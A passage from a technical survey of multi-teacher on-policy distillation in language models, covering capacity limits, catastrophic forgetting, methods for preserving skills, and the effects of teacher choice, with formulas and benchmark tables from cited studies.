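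$L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the loss added by limited capacity, which rises with the number of languages because $\phi$ is positive. The third is the loss added by limited data. It falls as languages are added, because training on one language helps with the others, so each needs less text of its own.

To keep both costs constant when the number of languages grows by a factor $r$, the developer has to change size and data per language as follows:

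$$\frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha}, \qquad \frac{D'}{D} = r^{\psi/\beta}.$$

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 languages, using 100 billion tokens for each, and wants to cover 40 languages at the same quality. Here $r = 4$, so the capacity term rises by a factor of $4^{0.11} = 1.16$. Longpre and colleagues calculate that a model 1.4 times as large, or 2.8 billion parameters, offsets this. Each language needs 32% less text, about 68 billion tokens, but the total rises from 1 trillion tokens to 2.74 trillion. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation, mostly because of the extra text.

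By this estimate, the curse is mild on average. But the formula treats all languages alike and assumes equal amounts of text for each. In separate measurements of language pairs, every other language considered hurt performance on Urdu and Pashto. Interference between pairs such as English and Chinese appeared early in training and hardly changed with longer training, but larger models reduced it, as would be expected if capacity were the limit.

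### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

Even when a network could learn each task alone, it may neglect one of them in a mixture. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this with 32 simple prediction tasks that appeared with different frequencies. A network of width $N$ could keep $N$ features. They proved that the lowest total loss comes from keeping those with the highest *utility*,

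$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much feature $j$ reduces that task's loss.

Suppose two tasks each have features worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If one task makes up 95% of the data, its first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so a network of width 4 learns nothing about that task, while one of width 5 learns its first feature. If the data is split equally, a network of width 4 learns two features of each task, which is two more for the task that was rare and two fewer for the other.

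Training the networks ten times longer did not help. Small networks learned something about the rare task each time it appeared, but training on the common tasks overwrote it before the next appearance. In wider networks, the common tasks' gradients had become so weak that the new knowledge survived. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned rare, complex tasks, and their gradients interfered less.

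### Specialists and small students

There is less evidence on specialists. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect large differences between combinations: related tasks can share stored information, while weakly related ones compete for space. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that, with weight merging, larger base models reach a lower loss and the benefit of each further specialist shrinks roughly as $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of specialists.

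In reinforcement learning, *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) reports that single-task networks stopped improving with size at about 64 million parameters, while a multi-task network still improved beyond 250 million. More tasks may need more parameters, but the multi-task network also had more data to learn from.

If a student's limited capacity makes it harder to learn from several specialists, the problem should be clearest in very small students. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 300-million-parameter model that Alibaba engineers built for phones and smart glasses. It was the largest model they tested that used less than 300 megabytes of memory and produced at least 200 tokens per second on a tablet. It learned from four specialists, in knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and coding. The engineers believe that domains compete more strongly in small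 models, so they controlled the mix of training data closely.

The engineers also chose *reverse KL divergence* as the distillation loss to suit a small student. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The forward version averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises the student for missing any answer to which the teacher gives substantial probability. The reverse version averages over the student's probabilities, so the student can put most of its probability on the teacher's main answers and leave out some alternatives.

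The student averaged 50.0 on eleven benchmarks, compared with 44.3 for Qwen3-0.6B and 46.8 for MiniCPM4-0.5B. Those two models come from other developers and have up to twice as many parameters. The student did especially well at following instructions, scoring 73.2 on the IFEval test, compared with 56.9 for Qwen3 and 52.1 for MiniCPM4. It did worse than both on C-Eval, a test of knowledge in Chinese, scoring 38.9 against their 44.1 and 68.0.

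This would make sense if facts take up more of a network's capacity than behaviors such as following instructions. But the models also had different training data, and MiniCPM4's large lead over the bigger Qwen3 on C-Eval shows that a larger model does not always score higher. The main results do not compare the student with its four teachers, so they do not show how much combining them reduced performance.

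Compressing the student's weights to 4 bits each lowered its average only to 49.6. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, similar compression reduced capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. The comparison is loose because Alibaba's engineers retrained the student to recover from the compression, but the result shows no sign that the student had reached its capacity.

### Telling a capacity limit from a training fault

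No single experiment identifies a capacity limit, but several together can:

| Experiment | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Distil each skill alone into the same network | The skill still falls short | Imperfect copying, or a single skill that is too much for the network |
| Train longer or change the mix of data | The loss disappears for every skill | A training fault |
| Train the same network by another method | It reaches the target on every skill | A training fault |
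| Enlarge the network | The loss disappears | A capacity limit, if the other experiments have ruled out a training fault |

Enlarging the network is not enough by itself, because larger networks are also easier to train.

Shaham and colleagues' smallest translation models nearly pass the whole test for a capacity limit. Networks of the same size did better when trained on one language pair alone, changing the training mix mostly moved the damage from some languages to others, and enlarging the network removed it. The interference Longpre and colleagues measured between pairs of languages also looks like a capacity limit. The average loss they measured from adding languages is harder to classify, because more training text also reduced it, though less than larger models did. Conneau and colleagues' result is mixed because the vocabulary explains part of the loss with 100 languages.

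So far, the losses from combining specialists have not been shown to come from a capacity limit. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters recovered 73.3% of the skill of larger specialists on agent tasks through MOPD, but 99.3% through supervised fine-tuning. The network was evidently large enough to hold those skills, although fine-tuning damaged its other abilities more than MOPD did. In the role-play experiment at Kuaishou, CaMOPD closed more than half of the gap that ordinary MOPD had left in general skills, again without a larger network. Neither result rules out a capacity limit as the cause of the remaining losses.

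*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) includes a baseline that most studies of specialists lack, which is how well a student does when it learns each skill alone. Separate copies of a 9-billion-parameter student learned from a mathematics, a coding and an instruction-following teacher, with two tests for each skill. The student averaged 57.1 on the six tests before training. The three trained copies, each scored only on the skill it had learned, averaged 60.3. A student that learned from all three teachers would have to match that average to show no negative transfer overall.

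Training separate students also had side effects, as the one that learned only instruction following lost 2.5 points on the coding tests. Lack of space is an unlikely explanation, because this student could already code before the training and was adding only one skill.

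## Why does new training erase older skills?

The student that learned only instruction following lost 2.5 points in coding, a mild case of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new skill damages an old one. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in small networks in 1989. It can happen while a specialist trains, when sequential RL moves to the next domain, or during distillation if no teacher covers the skill.

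### How the damage happens

When two skills share weights, a step that lowers the new skill's loss changes the old skill's loss by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$. Joint training computes both gradients, so when the old loss rises, its gradient grows and pulls the weights back. Training on the new skill alone never computes $g_{\text{old}}$, so the shared weights keep moving until the new loss stops falling, even if the old loss rises.

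New training can erase an old skill even when the network has room for both. Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. The old skill's loss is $a^2$, which is lowest at $a = 0$. The new skill's loss is $(a + b - 1)^2$, which is lowest when $a + b = 1$. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ would make both losses 0. But the new loss has the same slope in both weights, so training on it raises them equally and stops at $a = b = 0.5$. The new loss is then 0, but the old loss has risen from 0 to 0.25. The cosine test would not have detected this conflict at the start, because the old skill's gradient was zero there.

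### Is the skill gone or only unused?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic puzzles, using a larger model's answers as examples. On AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, its answers won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's before the training and 0.0% after. The training may have destroyed the ability to converse, or the model may have started to treat every message as a puzzle, and either would produce the same score.

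One way to test whether training has erased a skill or only stopped the model from using it is to change the prompt and leave the weights alone. If a reworded request or a few examples bring the skill back, the weights still contain it. Kotha and colleagues argued in 2024 that fine-tuned models often misidentify the task, and that a well-chosen prompt can correct this. A failed prompt is weak evidence that the skill is gone, because another prompt might work.

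The other experiment is to retrain the model briefly on the old skill and compare it with a control, a similar model that never had the skill and gets the same examples. If the first model recovers the skill much faster than the control learns it, some of the skill remained. Without the control, fast recovery could just mean that the skill is quick to learn. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that a little retraining can also revive toxic language that developers had tried to remove. A behaviour that has disappeared from a model's answers may therefore still be in its weights.

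The studies below mostly measure forgetting as a drop in scores, so their results cover both cases.

### Learning from one's own answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Because a method can appear to forget little only because it learned little, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new skill was mathematics.

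RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this. The model learns from answers it has just written, and it also learns from wrong answers by becoming less likely to repeat them. The team tested all four combinations on the chemistry questions. Whether or not the model learned from wrong answers, it forgot little when trained on its own current answers and more when trained on fixed ones.

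Chen and colleagues at Princeton reached the same conclusion with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop on the others, including mathematics and two safety tests. For the two largest models, the results in percentage points were:

| Model and new task | Gain, supervised | Drop elsewhere, supervised | Gain, RL | Drop elsewhere, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
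| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Training a model on its own answers limits forgetting only if the answers are recent. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned general knowledge from correct answers it had written before training began, its other scores fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points when it learned from the larger model's answers and 0.3 points with RL. In the two Qwen models tested, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. This takes much less compute than writing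 new answers at every step.

### Does forgetting follow the distance moved?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the further a model's answers on the new task move from those of the starting model, the more it forgets. They measure this distance as a KL divergence averaged over the starting model's probabilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which a small network says whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Any even digit counts as correct for an even image, so many different sets of probabilities score perfectly. Suppose the starting network answers "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.1 and some odd digit otherwise. The nearest perfect solution drops the odd digits and keeps the ratio between "4" and "8", giving probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its KL divergence from the starting network, averaged over the new probabilities, is 0.69. Training on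 fixed examples labelled "8" leads to an equally perfect solution with a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the nearest perfect solution.

In the toy task, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. For language models, the figure was 71%. Supervised fine-tuning of the toy network on correct labels chosen to minimize KL divergence caused even less forgetting than RL, so the advantage comes from where the model ends up rather than from RL itself.

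The Princeton results fit this law only in part. Across all models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. RL moved the models least and caused the least forgetting, as the law predicts, but the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning often did not fit. On arithmetic, training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the larger model's answers moved it 57% further than training it on its own old answers, yet caused slightly less forgetting (24.2 points against 25.3). These distances are estimates from 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

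In a simulation with simple probability curves, Chen and colleagues found that RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why a large shift on one task damages another, and they did not test the largest models.

*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the question to distillation by comparing reverse and forward KL divergence as the training loss. Students of both sizes trained with forward KL fell below their starting scores on two tests, one of instruction following and one of open-ended requests. This agrees with Chen and colleagues, who link RL to reverse KL and supervised fine-tuning to forward KL.

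On-policy distillation does not prevent all forgetting, however, and can even damage a skill that one of the teachers has. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) distilled five specialists into a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The tool-use specialist scored 28.1 on a customer-service test, but the student's score fell from 7.9 to 0.0. Although the student had few points to lose, training on its own answers did not prevent the loss.

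### Protecting old skills

The oldest defence is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training so that the loss becomes $L_{\text{new}} + w L_{\text{old}}$. In the two-weight network, this leads to $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which works for both skills. NVIDIA used replay to preserve instruction following and open-ended reasoning in the reasoning specialist behind its model Nemotron 3 Ultra. General material made up 7.5% of the 40 billion tokens in that specialist's supervised fine-tuning (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). However, replay requires developers to still have suitable data for every skill they want to keep.

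Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed *elastic weight consolidation* in 2017 for cases where the old data is no longer available. It adds a penalty for moving weights that matter to the old skill:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

$F_i$ estimates how strongly weight $i$ affects the old skill's outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight network, $F$ is positive for $a$ and zero for $b$, so training leaves $a$ at 0 and raises $b$ to 1. A penalty that treated both weights equally, such as $a^2 + b^2$, would stop training at $a = b = 1/3$, where both skills are imperfect.

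The link between weights and behaviour is much weaker in large networks. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, weight changes scaled by each weight's importance explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting. Two measures that ignored importance explained 34% and 58%, so the scaling gave no clear advantage.

A *KL penalty* acts on the model's outputs instead. In RL, it subtracts a multiple of the distance from the starting model, $\pi_0$, from the reward $r$:

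$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Developers usually compute this penalty on the new task's prompts, so it protects old skills only indirectly. Chen and colleagues removed it from their RL runs and found about the same amount of forgetting in every case except Llama models learning to follow instructions.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers combined the last idea with replay. During distillation, a frozen copy of the student from before distillation served as an extra teacher for areas that no specialist covered. The student answers a prompt from such an area, and each token $y_t$ gets the signal

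$$\log \pi_0(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far. At first the two models are identical and the signal is zero. If other training later lowers the probability of some token from 0.6 to 0.3, the signal becomes +0.69 and pushes the probability back up. This *self-teacher* needs only prompts, with no correct answers and no reward. It preserves the student's old mistakes along with its skills.

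*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a later model's self-teacher received 5% of prompts in the first stage of distillation and 10% in the second. Scores on some benchmarks had peaked within a few steps and then declined, so in the second stage NVIDIA's engineers dropped the agentic and reasoning specialists. They sent those prompts to a frozen copy of the first-stage student instead, to protect the skills it had just learned. Neither account of the method includes a run without the self-teacher, so it is unclear how much it helped.

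### A reference that moves with the student

A fixed reference can also hold the student back, because it lacks the skills the student is supposed to learn. In *Slow-Fast Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Capability Preservation*, Yin, Chu and colleagues (2026) instead move the reference slowly toward the student, averaging their weights after each step with 99.9% on the reference and 0.1% on the student. At that rate, the reference needs about 700 steps to close half the gap to a student that isn't changing, so in a short run it stays close to the starting model.

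For each token, the method compares the direction $u$ from the student's log-probabilities to the teacher's with the direction $s$ from the student's to the slow reference's. If $u \cdot s$ is negative, learning from the teacher would take the student further from the reference, so the method removes the part of $u$ that opposes $s$ and keeps the rest. PCGrad uses the same projection, but it works on weights rather than token probabilities and compares two tasks rather than a teacher and the student's own past. A second loss term keeps some of the ordinary distillation signal.

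The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group and Fudan University, distilled four specialists in understanding images. The 8-billion-parameter student's average scores were:

| Training | General benchmarks | Specialist benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.2 | 57.2 |
| Ordinary MOPD | 73.3 | 59.0 |
| MOPD with a fixed reference | 73.8 | 59.1 |
| MOPD with a slow reference, no projection | 72.3 | 57.0 |
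| Slow-fast MOPD | 76.4 | 60.4 |

The slow reference was worse than none until the projection was added, so most of the benefit seems to come from the projection. Smaller students benefited too. For one with 4 billion parameters, the general loss shrank from 2.8 points to 0.9. But the size of the advantage depends on tuning. Over all eleven benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 67.7 with the best weight for the second loss term and 66.1 with the worst one tried, compared with 65.5 for ordinary MOPD.

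Much of the forgetting may have a simpler cause, which is that training changed how the student answered rather than what it could do. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues lengthened the answers in one specialist's training data to make them more like the other specialists' answers. Ordinary MOPD then lowered the general average by 0.7 points, to 76.5, instead of by 3.9. But the longer answers hurt the specialist skill itself, fine visual detail. The student scored 40.7 on one test of it, down from 46.6 when ordinary MOPD used the original answers.

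### One domain after another

In sequential RL, which Ma and colleagues also ran as a baseline, every later stage can erode the skills learned before it. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in five stages: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. They report that later stages "rarely degrade" earlier results and sometimes improve them. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.8 before RL to 80.1 after all five stages.

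The NVIDIA team gives several reasons why older skills can survive later stages of RL. RL trains the model on its own answers, and rewards in different domains mostly favour the same qualities, such as accuracy and brevity. The team also kept the prompts of different stages separate and moved from general skills to specialised ones. They further argue that RL keeps sampling old behaviour as long as it remains useful. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a programming stage samples only answers to programming prompts and so doesn't test whether the model can still hold a conversation.

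Some training stages did conflict. Training on human preferences lowered scores for following exact instructions, because people may like an answer that breaks a strict rule about format or length. The next stage restored those scores. In an early trial, keeping mathematics prompts in the preference stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

The best training order depends on the model and the rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports damage in the other direction for the successor model. Instruction-following training lowered human preference scores, while preference training with a new reward model hardly affected instruction following, so the team trained instruction following first. Some RL stages also shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics.

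To repair such losses, the team added a distillation stage in the middle of the training sequence, using earlier checkpoints from the same project as teachers. The mathematics teacher was the checkpoint from before any RL. In a test using only mathematics prompts, 30 distillation steps raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, the teacher's level. That gain is less than one problem per attempt at the 30-problem competition. Skills largely survived in both projects, but the developers monitored benchmarks throughout and used the results to choose the training order and the repairs.

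### Skills that nobody checks

A skill can disappear unnoticed if no specialist teaches it and no benchmark measures it. A self-teacher helps only if the training prompts exercise that skill. For example, the first Nemotron-Cascade model learned tool calling during supervised fine-tuning, but none of its five RL stages practised it. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.4 on a tool-calling benchmark, compared with 68.1 for Qwen3-8B, another developer's model with the same base. Wang and colleagues' table of pre-RL scores omits this benchmark, so readers cannot tell from it whether RL lowered the score.

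Even a skill with its own specialist can go unmeasured. One of Nemotron 3 Ultra's specialists learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents and other tool results. A table in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* shows how much of the specialists' skill survived distillation on eleven benchmarks, but none of them tests resistance to such instructions.

The label "general" can also be misleading. In Yin and colleagues' study, it refers to five image question-answering tests. These would not detect a change in the model's writing style or in when it refuses.

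Developers can look for unexpected changes without a benchmark for every skill. They can run the old and new models on a broad sample of ordinary user prompts and measure the KL divergence between their output distributions on each prompt. A person can then review the prompts with large divergences and judge whether the new model's answers are worse.

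## How does one student learn from many teachers, and where does it fall short?

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the student learns from its own answers. Even with good teachers, it may learn only part of what they can do.

### One training step

Ma and colleagues describe MOPD in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a base model on a broad set of examples to produce a shared checkpoint. They then train a specialist for each domain from that checkpoint, usually by RL, and freeze it. Finally, the specialists become the teachers, and another copy of the shared checkpoint becomes the student. Teachers can also be trained without RL. According to *Motif 3*, six of that model's seven specialists went through RL, while the software-engineering specialist learned from example answers.

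In the third stage, every training step goes through the same operations:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from all the domains. Each prompt has a domain label.
2. The student writes an answer to each prompt.
3. The trainer sends each answer to the teacher for that prompt's domain.
4. The teacher reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token, given the text before it.
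5. The trainer adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The teacher's part is quick because it only scores the student's answers and doesn't write its own. Ma and colleagues ran each teacher as a separate service that scored finished answers while the student wrote others, and the teachers added almost no time. None of these steps checks whether an answer is correct, but a wrong answer is still useful because the teacher's probabilities show where the teacher would have continued differently.

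Let $y$ be the student's answer to a prompt from domain $d$, $|y|$ its length in tokens and $s_t$ the text before token $t$. At that point, the student gives a possible next token $v$ the probability $p_t(v) = \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$, and the teacher gives it $q_t(v) = \pi_d(v \mid s_t)$. The reverse KL divergence at this position is

$$D_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the average of $D_t$ over the answer, averaged again over prompts and the answers the student writes to them:

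$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_{|y|}}{|y|}\right].$$

Computing the full sum at every position is expensive, so Ma and colleagues mainly use a cheaper estimate based only on the token that the student wrote. If the text so far counts as fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t A_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad A_t = \log \pi_d(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

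This is the standard *policy gradient* from RL, where $A_t$ is the *advantage*, a number that determines whether training makes a token more or less likely. It is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Existing RL software can therefore run MOPD once developers change how it computes the advantage. Ma and colleagues limit $A_t$ to between −5 and 5 so that no single token dominates an update.

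### The signal at one token

Suppose the student has written "17 + 8 =" and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| 24 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 |
| 26 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

If the student writes "24", the advantage is log 0.1 − log 0.3 = −1.10, so the update makes "24" less likely. If it writes "25", the update makes "25" more likely. The average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.23, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores that produce these probabilities would change the probabilities to about 0.63, 0.21 and 0.16 and reduce the divergence from 0.23 to 0.08.

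A single token gives a noisy estimate, so some teams compare several. Ma and colleagues also tried summing over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. Each token contributes $p \log(p/q)$ to the sum, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ is the teacher's. This term is lowest at $p = q/e$, or about $0.37q$, so leaving the other tokens out of the sum would lead training to push the student's probability onto them. Adding $q - p$ to each term moves the minimum to $p = q$. With this correction, the recovery rate was 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the single-token version.

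Li, Zuo and colleagues also found that one sampled token worked about as well as longer lists (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2026). But Liang and colleagues got a recovery rate of 91.3% when they compared student and teacher on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and grouped all the others into one extra category. The rate was 74.3% without the extra category and 72.6% with only the sampled token. Their specialists had moved further from the shared checkpoint, through large-scale supervised fine-tuning as well as RL, which may have made a single token too noisy.

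### Exposure bias

In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text that the teachers wrote. This is simpler because the student doesn't have to generate text or, for agent tasks, use live tools during training. But as *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* points out, the student gets guidance only in situations that the teachers reached.

When the student is used, each token it writes becomes part of the text it must continue. If it makes a mistake that a teacher would not have made, it must continue from a kind of text that was not in its training data, which may lead to more mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called *exposure bias*.

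Suppose a student gets each token wrong with probability 0.0001, as long as the text so far resembles the teacher's. If it gets every token after its first mistake wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains about 48 wrong tokens on average. If it recovers immediately after each mistake, the average is 0.1.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors do accumulate in this way and make generated text worse. It also showed that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts recorded text, does not capture this accumulation. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise. A model with enough capacity could match its training text perfectly, and would then never generate text unlike what it was trained on. The bias should therefore matter most for students that copy their teachers imperfectly, as all students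 do in practice.

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch for the student, because it trains on the kind of text it will later have to continue. But the teacher has to judge text it would not have written. Li and colleagues measured the effect by cutting off a student's long mathematics answers at different points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but 2 points higher after 16,000. The experiment used only answers longer than 16,000 tokens, in which the student may already have gone wrong, so the teacher's lead may shrink more slowly in ordinary answers.

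A related problem is that training became unstable late in the run when answers were limited to 10,000 or 15,000 tokens. Limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best. In the 15,000-token run, the instability began near the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning.

A student that learns from its own text therefore does not necessarily learn more. In the agent-task experiment described earlier, supervised fine-tuning recovered more skill than MOPD did.

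### A stronger teacher with worse results

Ma and colleagues tested whether a stronger teacher helps. Their 30-billion-parameter student had a mathematics teacher that came from the same checkpoint. They replaced that teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is much larger and better at mathematics but has a different training history. They kept the same teachers for instruction following and software engineering.

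The average recovery rate over the three domains fell from 0.94 to 0.60, and the whole loss was in mathematics:

| Mathematics teacher | Tokens compared | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Recovery rate, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | – | 45.4 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Specialist from the same checkpoint | Sampled token | 51.5 | 65.3 | 0.94 |
| Specialist from the same checkpoint | Teacher's top 64 | 51.8 | 64.8 | 0.91 |
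| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Sampled token | 45.6 | 51.6 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Teacher's top 64 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.19 |

With the top-64 loss, training collapsed around step 18 and the student lost almost all its ability to solve competition problems, but its software-engineering score of 51.2 still matched the specialist's. A bad teacher in one domain can therefore ruin the student's performance in that domain without harming its performance in another.

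Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between student and teacher. At the start, the divergence between them was about 0.19 per token with the larger model and 0.04 with the specialist. The larger model often assigned low probability to the student's own tokens, so most of the signal made those tokens less likely without making a better alternative more likely. But the experiment changed the teacher's size and training history together, so it can't separate their effects.

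Li and colleagues' experiments come closer to doing so. They distilled two teachers of the same size and similar ability, each into a student with 1.7 billion parameters. One teacher had gone straight from pretraining to RL. Its most likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's, and it produced the better student. The other teacher's student eventually reached a similar overlap but still scored lower.

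A student can gain nothing even from a teacher in its own model family. Li and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter student recovered more than 80% of the gap to an RL-improved teacher of the same size, but gained nothing from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had a slightly higher score and had not been through that RL. When they used the RL-improved model as the student, training it with the 7-billion-parameter teacher returned it to about its level before RL. Training it with its own checkpoint from before RL, a much weaker teacher, had almost the same effect. MOPD trains a student to copy how a teacher writes, token by token, and copying even a high-scoring teacher can undo a skill.

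Some methods bring the student and teacher closer before distillation. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on 200,000 answers from a distant teacher, and on-policy distillation then worked better throughout. Liang and colleagues started from an average of the student's and specialists' weights. Starting from the unmodified student instead lowered their recovery rate from 91.3% to 71.4%.

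Developers can also keep the teachers close to the student by training new teachers from the improved student. Ma and colleagues did this for mathematics and instruction following, then distilled again. The recovery rate, still measured against the original specialists, rose from 0.94 to 0.99.

### Correct routing is not enough

*Open-MOPD*, a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, shows how much a student can fail to learn from its teachers even when they all start from the same model as the student. The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B-Base, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of mathematics, coding and instruction following. From that checkpoint, they trained one RL specialist for each domain. Every training prompt had a correct label, so no answer went to the wrong teacher.

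They also trained three separate students, each from one specialist. This is the baseline that Wang and colleagues' definition of negative transfer calls for. Each domain's score below is an average over two benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Average | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0% |
| Plain MOPD, one student | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
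| Three single-teacher students | 23.15 | 21.71 | 49.80 | 31.55 | 88.0% |
| Three specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100% |

The single-teacher students missed only 12% of the specialists' gain, so imperfect copying explains little of the shortfall. Most of the shortfall appeared when one student learned from all three teachers. The drop was largest in instruction following, where that student scored 6.16 points below the single-teacher student, compared with 1.89 in mathematics and 2.45 in coding.

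### Do the teachers disagree?

An obvious suspect was contradictory advice. The three teachers share many formatting words, connectives and reasoning phrases, and if they preferred different ones, the student would receive conflicting signals. To test this, the team had all three teachers score every token that the student wrote. Their measure of disagreement is the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability:

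$$c_t = \max_d \log \pi_d(y_t \mid s_t) - \min_d \log \pi_d(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The gap between teachers is measured in *nats*. A gap of 1 nat means that one teacher assigned a token $e \approx 2.7$ times the probability that another did. The average gap was 0.126 nat, a ratio of about 1.13. The gap exceeded 1 nat on only 0.62% of tokens, although the share was 3.9% in instruction following.

The team then removed the most disputed tokens from the loss. Removing the top 1%, 5% and 20% lowered the student's average score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points, respectively. In another run, the team replaced the assigned teacher with the average of all three wherever the teachers differed by no more than 1 nat, and the score fell by 0.83 points. The researchers concluded that disagreement of this kind was unlikely to be the main cause of the shortfall.

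That conclusion is reasonable for these teachers. Masking the first 1% of tokens caused most of the damage, which suggests that a specialist's knowledge is concentrated where it differs from the others. For example, a mathematics specialist should predict a different next step in a proof than a coding specialist.

The test can't show that disagreement is harmless in general, because all three teachers were capability specialists from the same checkpoint and none had aims opposed to another's. Developers do combine specialists whose aims might conflict. The twelve in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* include specialists for safety, human preference and abstention (declining to answer when unsure), as well as for coding, search and tool use.

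An average over tokens could also miss a serious conflict about values. In the lock-picking example, one specialist refuses with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the first token determines whether the answer is a refusal, the specialists differ by 2.2 nats on that token. If they agree on the rest of a 400-token answer, that difference adds only 0.0055 nat to the average. Even the 3.9% of tokens disputed in instruction following amounts to about 16 in a typical answer, and one may be enough to change what the rest of the answer says.

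### A fifth of the prompts, a hundredth of the tokens

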